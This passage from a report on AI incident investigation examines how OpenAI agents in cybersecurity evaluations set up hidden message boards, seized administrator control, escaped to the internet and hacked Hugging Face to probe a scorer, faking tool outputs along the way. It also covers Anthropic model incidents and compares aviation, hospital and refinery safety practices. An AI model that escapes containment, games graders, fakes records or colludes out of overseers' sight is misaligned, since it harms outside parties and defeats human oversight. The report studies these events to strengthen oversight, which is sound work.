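| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert | Responders trace it to a cybersecurity evaluation; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service | OpenAI takes the service offline, rebuilds it and tells the supplier about the flaw |
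| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board | None recorded |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | None recorded |
| 19 July | An alert concerns agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stops the evaluation and connects its agents to the break-in the next day |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have connected these events until after the break-in. On-call staff treated the June alert as a question about one evaluation run. The July responders treated their incident as a security breach, so they looked for the hole and closed it. Each response made some sense given how the people handling it saw the problem. But agents kept finding ways to communicate and get online, and repairing one service didn't stop them. They were back on the internet within about a day of the restart. Some had been trained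 while the earlier message board existed, so OpenAI had closed one route but was still running agents that had learned to look for others.

OpenAI states that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Yet the responders to the June alert had already linked the activity to an improvised message board, and the internal team had seen signs of it a month before that. Either this information hadn't reached the people in charge of the response, or they hadn't understood what it meant. Ezell and colleagues note that aviation and healthcare systems record near misses as well as accidents, which lets analysts study them together. A shared log of this kind would have shown the July responders that this was at least the third warning.

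The June advice may have looked better at the time than it does now, because the evaluation asked agents to hack software and staff could easily have taken signs of hacking for normal behaviour. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice, and its two accounts differ slightly on how far the company fell short. The technical report says some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

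Detection also depended partly on luck. The activity behind the 19 July alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's staff made the connection only when they found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role much later, or from Hugging Face, whose investigation had found an OpenAI address.

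Very little of this could appear in a public database at the time. The OECD's monitor combines the incident with similar ones at Anthropic in one entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), which summarizes the escapes, the breaches and the reaction in Congress. The entry dates from 10 August, more than two weeks before OpenAI published the details of the June alert and the restart.

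### Two inquiries and their limits

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) were unusually open about the terms they worked under.

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood Research |
|---|---|---|
| Who set the scope | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates; the two sides agreed on seven questions |
| Time taken | 19 July to 26 August | Six days on site between 29 July and 16 August |
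| Period covered | April to July | 26 June to 13 July, with nearly all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Main evidence | Internal logs, training and evaluation records | About 1,300 agent transcripts, over 70,000 messages and files, and conversations with nine researchers |
| Outside support | Lawyers and security experts, including the company CrowdStrike | No payment, but about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models |
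| Control over the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

OpenAI said it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These are sensible limits for studying the attack, but they exclude the internal team's observation in late May, which is probably the most important event for understanding the organisation.

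A longer investigation period alone would not have been enough. The June alert and the July restart both fell within the official period, but the seven questions covered only the models, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training and whether it was part of a broader pattern. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask on-call staff about their advice.

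They may not have known how much the agreement left out when they accepted the scope on 29 July. One of them later wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the work began a week before OpenAI revealed more in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. In that talk, OpenAI disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May.

Redactions seem to have mattered less than scope. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the published report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while a private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some others and state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

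OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding answers online, but the outside inquiry by Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the automated scorer worked. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answers would not deter an agent trying to fool the scorer.

The investigators' evidence had two unusual weaknesses. At least 96 transcripts contained tool outputs that agents had faked, apparently as small experiments, so the investigators couldn't fully trust the record. The transcripts were also so long that they had to leave much of the reading to AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that their AI assistants had much worse judgement than human researchers and were hard to check.

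### Questions about the organisation

Neither inquiry answered the following questions:

- Who heard about the internal team's observation in May, and why did it go no further?
- What were the on-call staff's reasons on 27 June, and could they have stopped the run themselves?
- Who approved the restart on 7 July, and what did they know about the earlier events?
- Who decided which evaluations to monitor?
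- Did a deadline affect any of these decisions?

OpenAI acknowledges part of the gap, describing its report as focused on technical lessons and saying in August that it was still reviewing how staff had responded to the early signs. Restarting two days after finding a serious compromise could suggest haste or, equally, confidence that the repair had worked. The messages approving the restart would help to explain the decision, as the drafts of the Cabinet proposal did for Robodebt.

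The question about monitoring matters because OpenAI already had a suitable tool. Its monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, and they covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI states that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it wasn't a blind test, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI doesn't explain whether the evaluations went unmonitored because of cost, because the tests were judged safe, or because nobody was responsible for checking.

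The best-supported lasting condition in either report is the design of the test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the people who created the test had warned that some might be impossible. These tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

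The comparison is good evidence that removing these tasks, or letting agents give up safely, would lower the rate of such behaviour, though it doesn't prove that removing them would have prevented the attack. It also raises the organisational question of why OpenAI kept using so many tasks that its models had never solved.

### Objections from Congress

Members of Congress from both parties thought the inquiries were too narrow. In a letter to OpenAI, Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman, objected that "hand-picked investigators" with six days of supervised access were no substitute for releasing the logs. He asked how often OpenAI's models had gained unauthorised internet access, and how often in the past year an internal model had exceeded its authority. The answers would show whether the events of July were exceptional. Casar overstates one point when he says that OpenAI let evaluations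 continue after both the June and July warnings. OpenAI seems to have paused cybersecurity evaluations in July, though only for about two days.

Senator Blumenthal (2026) complained that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only a single week. The second claim is close to the truth, since the official period was 18 days but almost all the evidence came from the last seven. Blumenthal also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on an abandoned German website. In the full letter, included in *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal), he writes that those researchers suggest OpenAI knew about the site by June and cut off access. If they are right, the company had handled yet another related event separately. He also asks when the board's Safety and Security Committee learned of the breaches, a question about a higher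 level of the organisation than either inquiry examined.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened a separate investigation and asked OpenAI to provide, by 1 October, the internal communications and reasons for leaders' decisions that the two inquiries lack. A spokesperson told CyberScoop (*Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*) that OpenAI had investigated extensively and published a detailed report.

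Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compared the arrangement to letting an aircraft manufacturer limit the investigation of a crash. Fortune (2026) used the comparison to argue for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence. The comparison is fair about the investigation's scope but a little harsh on OpenAI's conduct. The investigators originally planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI twice invited them back and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. The investigators called OpenAI's staff forthcoming and the exercise an excellent precedent.

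The investigators themselves gave a better reason for caution, which is that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They write that such considerations "impacted judgment calls we made" in drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment doesn't remove this pressure, because the company still controls whether the investigators can come back.

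### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's reforms give some indirect evidence of what had been missing. The company is writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations.

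The 30-minute rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue a run, which improves on advice that a run need not stop. It is less clear that the rule would have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert that day was real, and the responders correctly identified its source, but they could still have rated it as minor or decided that a hacking test was behaving as expected. The rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as severe and staff had understood that knowing an alert's source does not make it a false alarm.

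One outside check followed in October. According to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. The check partly fills the gap the first agreement left on safeguards, but it doesn't test whether a warning from one team now reaches the people who can act on it.

### METR's call for root cause investigations

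METR had made a broader proposal in late July, before its work at OpenAI began. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly. METR had already documented 44 such incidents in a report that May, using information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

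Investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have behaved worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the root cause, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned fixes would address that cause or only this incident.

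Investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally they could also retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests shorter initial inquiries to establish basic facts.

The inquiry at OpenAI was closer to the shorter kind. Six of its seven questions resembled ones METR had proposed, but the inquiry excluded the search for causes in training. The investigators could run GPT-5.6 Sol but not the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to that model even for its own researchers.

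Even the full proposal would explain a model's behaviour better than a company's. It mostly uses "root cause" to mean a cause in training, whereas for the NTSB the term could include an absent safety manager. Tracing the message boards to a training run would not explain why nobody stopped that run after the internal team's observation in May. The access METR lists includes interviews with staff, so adding questions about escalation, approval and deadlines would be a fairly small change. Companies might resist these questions more than the technical ones, because the answers could help somebody suing them.

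### Anthropic's search through old tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet and found three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. Incident counts rarely come with the measure of exposure needed to calculate such a rate.

Anthropic's first review undercounted the incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR's outside investigation of the incidents, the company found a batch of transcripts that its review had missed. According to SecurityWeek, the batch contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into another organisation's system in January. This incident had gone unreported for about seven months, and Anthropic found it because METR's investigation gave it a reason to look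 again.

The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October raise the same question about repeated events, since a model filed some in May and others in August. An investigator would have to find out whether anyone at Anthropic noticed the May applications before August, because the dates don't show this. If nobody did, the company needed better monitoring, but if somebody did, it needed a way to make changes in response before the next test.

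Anthropic has since promised to publish regularly what it learns about its models' behaviour, with criteria for what it will report and when. It has also set requirements for outside partners that test unreleased models without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. These requirements matter because such tests divide responsibility between the developer, which supplies the model, and the partner, which often runs the environment. An investigator who examined only one organisation could miss a check that each had left to the other.

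## Getting people to report and findings acted on

An investigation starts with a report that something went wrong, and it prevents further harm only if someone acts on the findings. AI companies have had little time to show how well they do either. Aviation and medicine have decades of experience with both, but aviation's results are very different from medicine's.

### How pilots report their own mistakes

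In October 1974 a United Airlines flight had an incident that foreshadowed the crash of a TWA airliner two months later. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the warning only within the company. But AOPA, an association of pilots and aircraft owners, says that United did report the incident, and that the Federal Aviation Administration said it didn't know what to do with the information.

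The FAA, which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, set up a reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* explains that the FAA recognised these powers would discourage people from trusting the programme, so it asked NASA, which cannot punish pilots, to act as a neutral host. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, taking voluntary reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew.

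Reporting is also in a pilot's own interest. Someone who accidentally breaks a rule and sends NASA a report within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or conduct that suggests a lack of competence. It excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. A separate regulation restricts the use of the reports themselves in disciplinary action (cited in NASA, 2021).

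NASA handles a report in several steps:

1. Two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, screen it within five working days.
2. If they spot a hazard, they can alert whoever has the power to fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. They combine reports about the same event and choose some for fuller analysis.
4. An analyst may telephone the reporter to clarify what happened.
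5. NASA removes all identifying details, returns the strip of the form that bears the reporter's name, and destroys the original.

The returned strip proves that the pilot filed in time, so the pilot can claim the waiver even though NASA no longer knows who they are. The drawback is that nobody can ask the pilot more questions later.

The system received about 400 reports a month at first and 8,841 a month in 2023. By the end of that year, it had received 2,068,784 in total. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, gives an average of 11,000 a month for 2025. People are clearly willing to report, but the number of reports also rises and falls with air traffic. It fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of flights.

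NASA's *ASRS Database Online* warns that the agency does not verify the reports. InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, reported in an older article that staff fully processed only 20% of them. The system's director said in the article that funding had been flat since 1997.

### From a report to a promised repair

In 2023 NASA sent Los Angeles International Airport a notice about confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the official standards. An inspector checking for breaches would therefore have found nothing wrong, but the airport accepted that pilots might struggle to make out the markings in bad weather. It promised to repaint and enlarge an "X" on the pavement and move it closer to the runway edge, so that nobody would mistake the area for one in use.

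NASA cannot order such changes. It sends urgent warnings as Alert Bulletins and less urgent ones as For Your Information notices, and discusses some of them with the FAA in a monthly call. From 2014 to 2023 it issued roughly one alert for every 600 reports. The most common subject was the condition of airport facilities, followed by aircraft systems. Neither staffing nor scheduling was a named subject, although 214 of about 1,550 alerts were classed as "other". Alerts probably work best for hazards that someone is clearly responsible for fixing, such as a faint marking or a wrong chart.

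NASA also uses reports about lasting pressures. It publishes a selection on airline crew fatigue, and its research includes studies of time pressure. Pilots evidently volunteer information about their working conditions. Such information is rare in the press reports that make up AI incident databases. Because NASA removes identifying details, however, outsiders can learn that tired crews make a certain mistake, but probably not which airline's schedule tires them.

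Reports sometimes contribute to industry-wide rules. AOPA traces the "sterile cockpit" rule to ASRS reports. The rule forbids non-essential conversation and tasks during critical phases of flight.

### Recommendations that nobody has to follow

The NTSB investigates crashes, while regulators such as the FAA write and enforce safety rules. This separation lets investigators criticise a regulator, as they did after the Uber crash, but it also means they can only recommend changes. The board is fairly small for its task. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), it asked for US$145 million and 445 full-time staff to cover every mode of transport.

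Estimates of how often people follow the NTSB's recommendations depend on who is counting and which recommendations they include. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate between 80.5% and 82.5% for every year from 1988 to 2008. The rate varies so little that it may be cumulative, which would hide a bad year. In 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, according to NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* (2026). Counting each recipient separately, it closed 67 recommendations that year with an acceptable response and nine with an unacceptable one.

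Journalists have reported less favourable figures. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* examined 25 years of recommendations to the FAA and found that the board had marked nearly 25% as closed with unacceptable action or replaced them with new ones after another crash. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), in the rail magazine Trains, describes a journalism centre's analysis which found that the rail regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations. These counts use different starting points, so they don't refute the board's figure of about 80%, but they suggest that the average can be high even when one regulator rarely acts.

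The response to recommendations from a single crash can also vary. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The board issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately, according to the NTSB. The board finished its investigation a year after the crash and made 50 more recommendations. Six months later its chair, Jennifer Homendy, complained in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (2026) that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the safety gaps. She wanted Congress to act, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair pleads for urgency from Congress* (2026).

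Even a recommendation that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) closes as acceptable may not have made anyone safer. The board uses that label when the recipient reports completing the action and the action complies with what the board asked for. On an archived page explaining such labels, the NTSB says it does not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations.

### Root cause analysis in hospitals

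Hospitals borrowed root cause analysis from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Since 1997, the body that accredits most American hospitals has required it after the most serious events. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a hospital where a surgeon implanted the wrong lens during a routine cataract operation. The investigators found that an assistant and the surgeon had each brought a lens into the operating room, and that the double check had failed. The hospital responded with training, better documentation, a poster about double checks and a new protocol that made the surgeon responsible for choosing the lens. A year later another patient at the same hospital received the wrong lens, and this time the surgeon had chosen it.

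Peerally and colleagues identify eight weaknesses in the way hospitals use the method:

- The name encourages people to look for a single cause.
- Local staff usually investigate, without the training of professional accident investigators.
- Deadlines and workplace loyalties shape the report, and a team may stop at a cause that suits everyone.
- The proposed remedies are often weak.
- Staff hear little about the results.
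- Each team studies one event in one organisation.
- Hospitals promise not to blame anyone, while courts and disciplinary panels still do.
- Some of the causes lie with outsiders, such as equipment suppliers, whom the hospital doesn't control.

They also cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45% to 70% of the resulting actions. If a team knows its hospital cannot redesign a supplier's product, it has a strong incentive to recommend a poster instead.

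Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined what teams proposed in 302 root cause analyses at one American teaching hospital between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of these, the team proposed nothing because it had decided that staff had met the standard of care. The Los Angeles airport, by contrast, promised to repaint its pavement even though it had met its standards.

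The other 106 analyses contained 499 proposed solutions. (The abstract gives 731, but the paper's table and percentages fit 499.) The most common were training (20%), process changes (19.6%) and reminders of existing policy (15.2%). Changes to the physical environment and computer systems together made up 9.4%. After surgeons left a sponge inside a patient, one team concluded that the policy on counting sponges was "effective as written" and proposed reminding staff of it at meetings.

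Kellogg and colleagues did not grade each solution's strength, so their claim that the most common ones were weak relies on how safety researchers rank such measures in general. Their study also covers only one hospital, and a period long ago. But *Our first review*, an evaluation of root cause analysis in Hong Kong's public hospitals, also found that most recommendations were weak, and attributed this partly to the investigators' lack of training in systems thinking.

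### Three levels of corrective action

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. Health researchers use a simplified version with three levels. In the table below, the poster and the training come from the hospital's plan, and the other examples are illustrations. The last column applies the levels to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

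| Level | How it works | Wrong lens | AI agents escaping a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination or substitution (strongest) | Removes the hazard or replaces it with something safer | Only the lens for this patient may enter the room | Drop the tasks that no model has ever solved |
| Design control | Puts a barrier between people and the hazard | A scanner keeps the package locked if the lens doesn't match the patient's record | Run the test on machines with no connection to the internet |
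| Administrative control (weakest) | Asks people to behave differently | A poster and training on double checks | Tell on-call staff to escalate warnings |

The ranking is plausible, because a tired surgeon can overlook a poster but cannot implant a lens that isn't there. However, it has less experimental support than its wide use suggests. Kellogg and colleagues note that no trials have tested root cause analysis or the solutions it produces. The levels can also be hard to tell apart in practice. One study of English mental health care, described below, counted a traffic-light chart for escalating risk as a design control, though the chart works only if staff use it.

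The hierarchy may also underrate actions that address structural causes. Restoring a second operator to each of Uber's test cars might rank low because it would still rely on a person paying attention, yet it would reverse the staffing decision that left operators unsupervised. An investigator should therefore consider both an action's level in the hierarchy and whether it changes the lasting condition behind the incident.

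### Collecting reports instead of learning from them

Carl Macrae, who later wrote the study of Uber's 24 sources of risk, thinks hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's incident reporting. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) contrasts two examples that early advocates of patient safety had used. In the first, somebody finds a defective orange wire in an aircraft, and every airline with that type of aircraft checks for it. The second is British Airways' 47 filing cabinets of old investigations, which nobody had the staff to search for trends. Health services wanted a problem found in one place to be checked for everywhere, but they built stores of reports like British Airways' instead.

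Macrae argues that this happened because hospitals treated reports as data. A health service that wants better data asks for more reports, longer forms and finer categories. Staff reported 1.7 million incidents to the national system for England and Wales in roughly a year. About a fifth were falls, and most of those reports added little new information. Staff spent time filing and sorting reports, and managers used the totals to judge performance, which gives people a reason to manipulate the totals. Macrae takes repeated reports of the same kind of event as a sign that a hospital's staff are good at reporting incidents but don't learn enough from them.

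In the airlines that Macrae describes, a report is only a reason to look further. An independent safety team reads it, decides whether to investigate, and makes managers account for the improvements that follow. The first report can be short, biased or wrong, because the investigation supplies the detail.

This is a serious criticism of AI incident databases, whose maintainers have put much of their effort into categories and counts. But it doesn't mean AI reports can be brief, because Macrae's advice assumes that an investigator will follow up, and the AIID has no investigators. If nobody will interview the staff, the report and its attached articles are all anyone will have.

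Searching reports already on file also has some value. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a published reply, comes from a group that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care and developed a method for learning from them. The two positions are compatible if analysts use such searches to decide what to investigate.

### England's change of framework

England's National Health Service (NHS) has tried to correct several of these faults at once. Its Serious Incident Framework, published in 2010 and revised in 2015, defined serious incidents mainly by their harmful results (see *Closing investigations*). Every incident that met the definition needed further investigation, with a full internal report due within 60 working days.

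By 2018 NHS Improvement, the national body responsible, had concluded that the framework was failing. Organisations had to investigate everything above a threshold, which had produced many reports but little change. Its paper, *The future of NHS patient safety investigations*, reports that organisations struggled to meet the framework's requirements, investigations were generally poor, patients and families often lacked support, and hospitals did not carry out improvements effectively.

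The replacement is the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF). *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) reports that early adopters received a first version in 2020, NHS England launched the full version in August 2022, and PSIRF became compulsory from autumn 2023 for NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals and other services. NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2022) states that PSIRF is "not an investigation framework".

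| | Serious Incident Framework | PSIRF |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a full investigation | An incident that meets the definition of "serious" | National requirements for certain events, plus priorities that each trust sets in a published plan |
| Other responses | Mostly a lesser version of the same process | Team discussions after an event (after action reviews), analysis of themes across many events |
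| Method | Root cause analysis | A study of how tasks, tools, people, surroundings and the organisation interact |
| Patients and families | Often little involved | Trusts must engage them |

A trust can now spend its time on ten similar minor events instead of one severe one, which is the change most relevant to structural causes. But it could also misuse this discretion to avoid awkward subjects.

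*From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from before and after one large mental health trust adopted the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF). Full investigations fell from 28 in a year to seven. The researchers scored all seven new reports and a random seven of the old ones on qualities such as involving families and avoiding blame. The average score rose from 1.09 to 1.73 out of 2. They acknowledge that this is partly circular, because NHS England's scoring tool describes what a PSIRF report should look like.

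The recommendations did not become stronger. Administrative controls made up 82% of them under the old framework and 89% under the new one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The most common recommendation in both periods was to remind staff of a policy or standard. However, the new reports made more recommendations, about 19 each compared with eight before. Together, they contained 15 actions from the two stronger levels, compared with ten in the old sample.

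But the trust now produces far fewer reports. If the seven old reports were typical of all 28, full investigations used to produce about 40 stronger actions a year and now produce 15. The trust may have made up the difference through after action reviews and other responses, which the study did not cover. The incidents also differed, since all seven new investigations concerned homicides or non-accidental deaths. One trust and 14 reports are too few to show whether the framework works, but they suggest that better investigations do not necessarily lead to better remedies.

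National findings are similar. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates patient safety across England, drew on feedback from hundreds of investigators for *Investigating under the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF)*. Staff welcomed the move away from blame but often lacked the skill or support to use the new methods. There was no central funding, and some staff trained in their own time. Investigations involving several organisations often covered only one part of a patient's care. The charity Patient Safety Learning reviewed 13 trusts' plans and found them weak on turning lessons into action.

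None of these evaluations measures whether patients are safer. Health Innovation Network's *Piloting the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) in General Practice (GP)* (2026) is also about how practices adopted the framework. A larger national study, which Macrae is helping to lead, was due to end in summer 2025, but THIS Institute's *Evaluating the patient safety incident response framework* still lists it as in progress.

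### Whether reporting made anyone safer

Flying became much safer in the decades after the ASRS began. But aircraft, navigation equipment, training and air traffic control all improved over the same period, so the timing alone is weak evidence that the ASRS made flying safer. NASA's figures measure activity, such as reports received and alerts sent, not accidents prevented.

Better evidence comes from following one report through to a change. In Los Angeles, someone reported a hazard, NASA passed it on, and the airport promised a specific repair and gave the reason. It is hard to see what else would have prompted the promise then. A similar notice led an FAA office to discover that two of its charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and to arrange a correction. These cases show that reporting can prompt organisations to deal with hazards, though not how many crashes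 it prevents, and fixing any single marking probably prevents none.

Medicine is a useful comparison for AI because its experience suggests that reporting is not enough to prevent harm. Hospitals adopted reporting and root cause analysis on a huge scale, but safety did not improve to a similar degree. Kellogg and colleagues write that the rate of harm to patients had stayed about the same despite more than 15 years of effort. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a later paper on Australia and other countries, concludes that current incident reviews do not effectively reduce preventable harm.

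This comparison is also limited, because patients are already ill, their treatment varies more than a flight does, and hospitals may have become better at detecting harm, which would hide any improvement in safety. Repeated accidents are also weaker evidence that investigations failed than they seem. The American hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied left objects inside patients 25 times in eight years, but it performed about 35,000 operations a year, so this happened in roughly one in 11,000 operations. Nobody knows how many cases there would have been without the investigations.

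A stronger test would compare organisations that changed at different times. Some trusts in England adopted PSIRF years before others, so researchers could compare how rates of harm changed in the early and late groups. They would need to measure harm from patients' records rather than from the number of reports, which the framework might itself alter.

### What AI companies could copy

Aviation's use of a neutral host for incident reports would be fairly easy to copy. The EU's AI Office both receives incident reports and enforces the law, so an engineer with doubts about a shortened test has good reason to hesitate before reporting to it. In the United States, NIST has technical staff and doesn't fine AI companies, so it could plausibly collect AI incident reports as NASA does for aviation.

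The waiver is harder to transfer to AI. It works because pilots hold a licence that the FAA can suspend, and few AI engineers need a licence to do their jobs. They are more likely to fear that their employer will fire or sue them, which a regulator's leniency wouldn't prevent, so they would need a different kind of legal protection. Companies mainly fear regulators, customers and lawsuits, and a waiver of fines would address only the first.

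Removing names would also protect people at AI companies less than it protects pilots. An anonymous report about a wrong turn could come from any of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable models, and each has its own tools and launch dates. A report that a developer cut its safety evaluation to a single week before a rival's announcement would identify the company, and perhaps the team. The host could publish only combined findings, such as how many developers had shortened a test that year, but readers would lose the details that explain why.

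Rivalry between companies is a smaller obstacle to sharing warnings than it seems. Airlines compete too, and the ASRS exists partly because a warning at one airline did not reach another in time. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records and found similar incidents. This response is close to Macrae's orange wire, but it depended on OpenAI choosing to publish.

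AI products change much faster than aircraft. The NTSB took a year to investigate the Washington collision, whereas OpenAI released and began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days. By the time an investigator explains a fault in a model, the developer may have replaced that model. Findings about the organisation should stay useful for longer, since a rule about who may restart a suspended test also applies to the next model. Slow investigations are therefore better suited to structural causes than to technical ones.

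Recommendations have less effect because AI developers share few standards. When the NTSB persuades the FAA to change a rule, every airline has to comply. An AI investigator would often have to persuade each developer separately, and a developer that had never accepted the standard behind a recommendation could reply that its own practice was just as safe. National practices, such as those NIST and the security agencies published in October 2026, could become a common reference, but they are voluntary.

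The easiest practice to copy is the NTSB's public list of recommendations and responses. An AI version could give each recommendation an owner and a deadline, and record whether it removes a hazard or only asks staff to be careful, and what lasting condition it is meant to change. A company's word that it has finished should not be enough to close an entry. OpenAI's new escalation rules, for example, are mostly administrative controls. An outsider could test them by sending a realistic warning to one team and checking whether it reaches someone with the power to stop the run.

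## Writing a report on structural causes

A list of recommendations is useful only once somebody has found a condition that needs to change. Most reporting rules require companies to report only after a harmful event, so outsiders rarely learn of a shortened evaluation or an overloaded monitoring team until it has contributed to harm. A structural report would cover such conditions. A company would file it periodically, or when a pattern appeared, whether or not a serious event had occurred.

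No law seems to require a full report of this kind from AI developers yet. Oil companies and large online platforms produce something similar, with mixed results.

### Texas City and the wrong measure of safety

On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud that exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, found that BP had judged the refinery's safety largely by its rate of personal injuries.

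The injury rate was low, but it mostly measures accidents such as falls and cuts, which have little to do with whether a tower's level gauge works. BP set a target of cutting the budget by 25% in 1999 and again for 2005, although much of the equipment was in disrepair. The board also counted eight serious releases from the same vent system between 1994 and 2004.

In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute, an industry body, published a standard with four tiers of safety indicator. The last column of the table below suggests equivalents for an AI developer.

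| Tier | What refineries count | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaks with serious consequences | An agent breaks into another company's systems |
| 2 | Smaller leaks | An agent escapes a test environment and harms nobody |
| 3 | Demands on safety equipment, such as a relief valve opening | A monitor blocks an agent's attempt to get online |
| 4 | Management of safety, such as overdue inspections | Waived tests and overdue repairs |

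Companies can publish the first two tiers as rates per 200,000 hours worked, to adjust for exposure. Under the standard, the other two are mainly for internal use, because each site has its own equipment and procedures. Outsiders therefore see the least data from the fourth tier, which is closest to structural causes. An AI version would need at least a few fourth-tier indicators that every developer defines the same way.

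### Yearly risk reports from online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is the nearest legal precedent. Its main duty, as described in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026), requires very large online platforms and search engines to identify, assess and mitigate "systemic risks" and report on this every year. They must consider how they design their services as well as what users post, and pay for an independent audit.

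The reports have disappointed most people who have studied them. Nineteen platforms and search engines published their first assessments and audits in late 2024. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre, found that these gave too little attention to platform design and lacked specific data, metrics and methods. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found that the reports published in November 2025 made no substantive progress in dealing with risks to elections and public debate. EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026) expressed doubt that the assessments would provide meaningful accountability in their current form.

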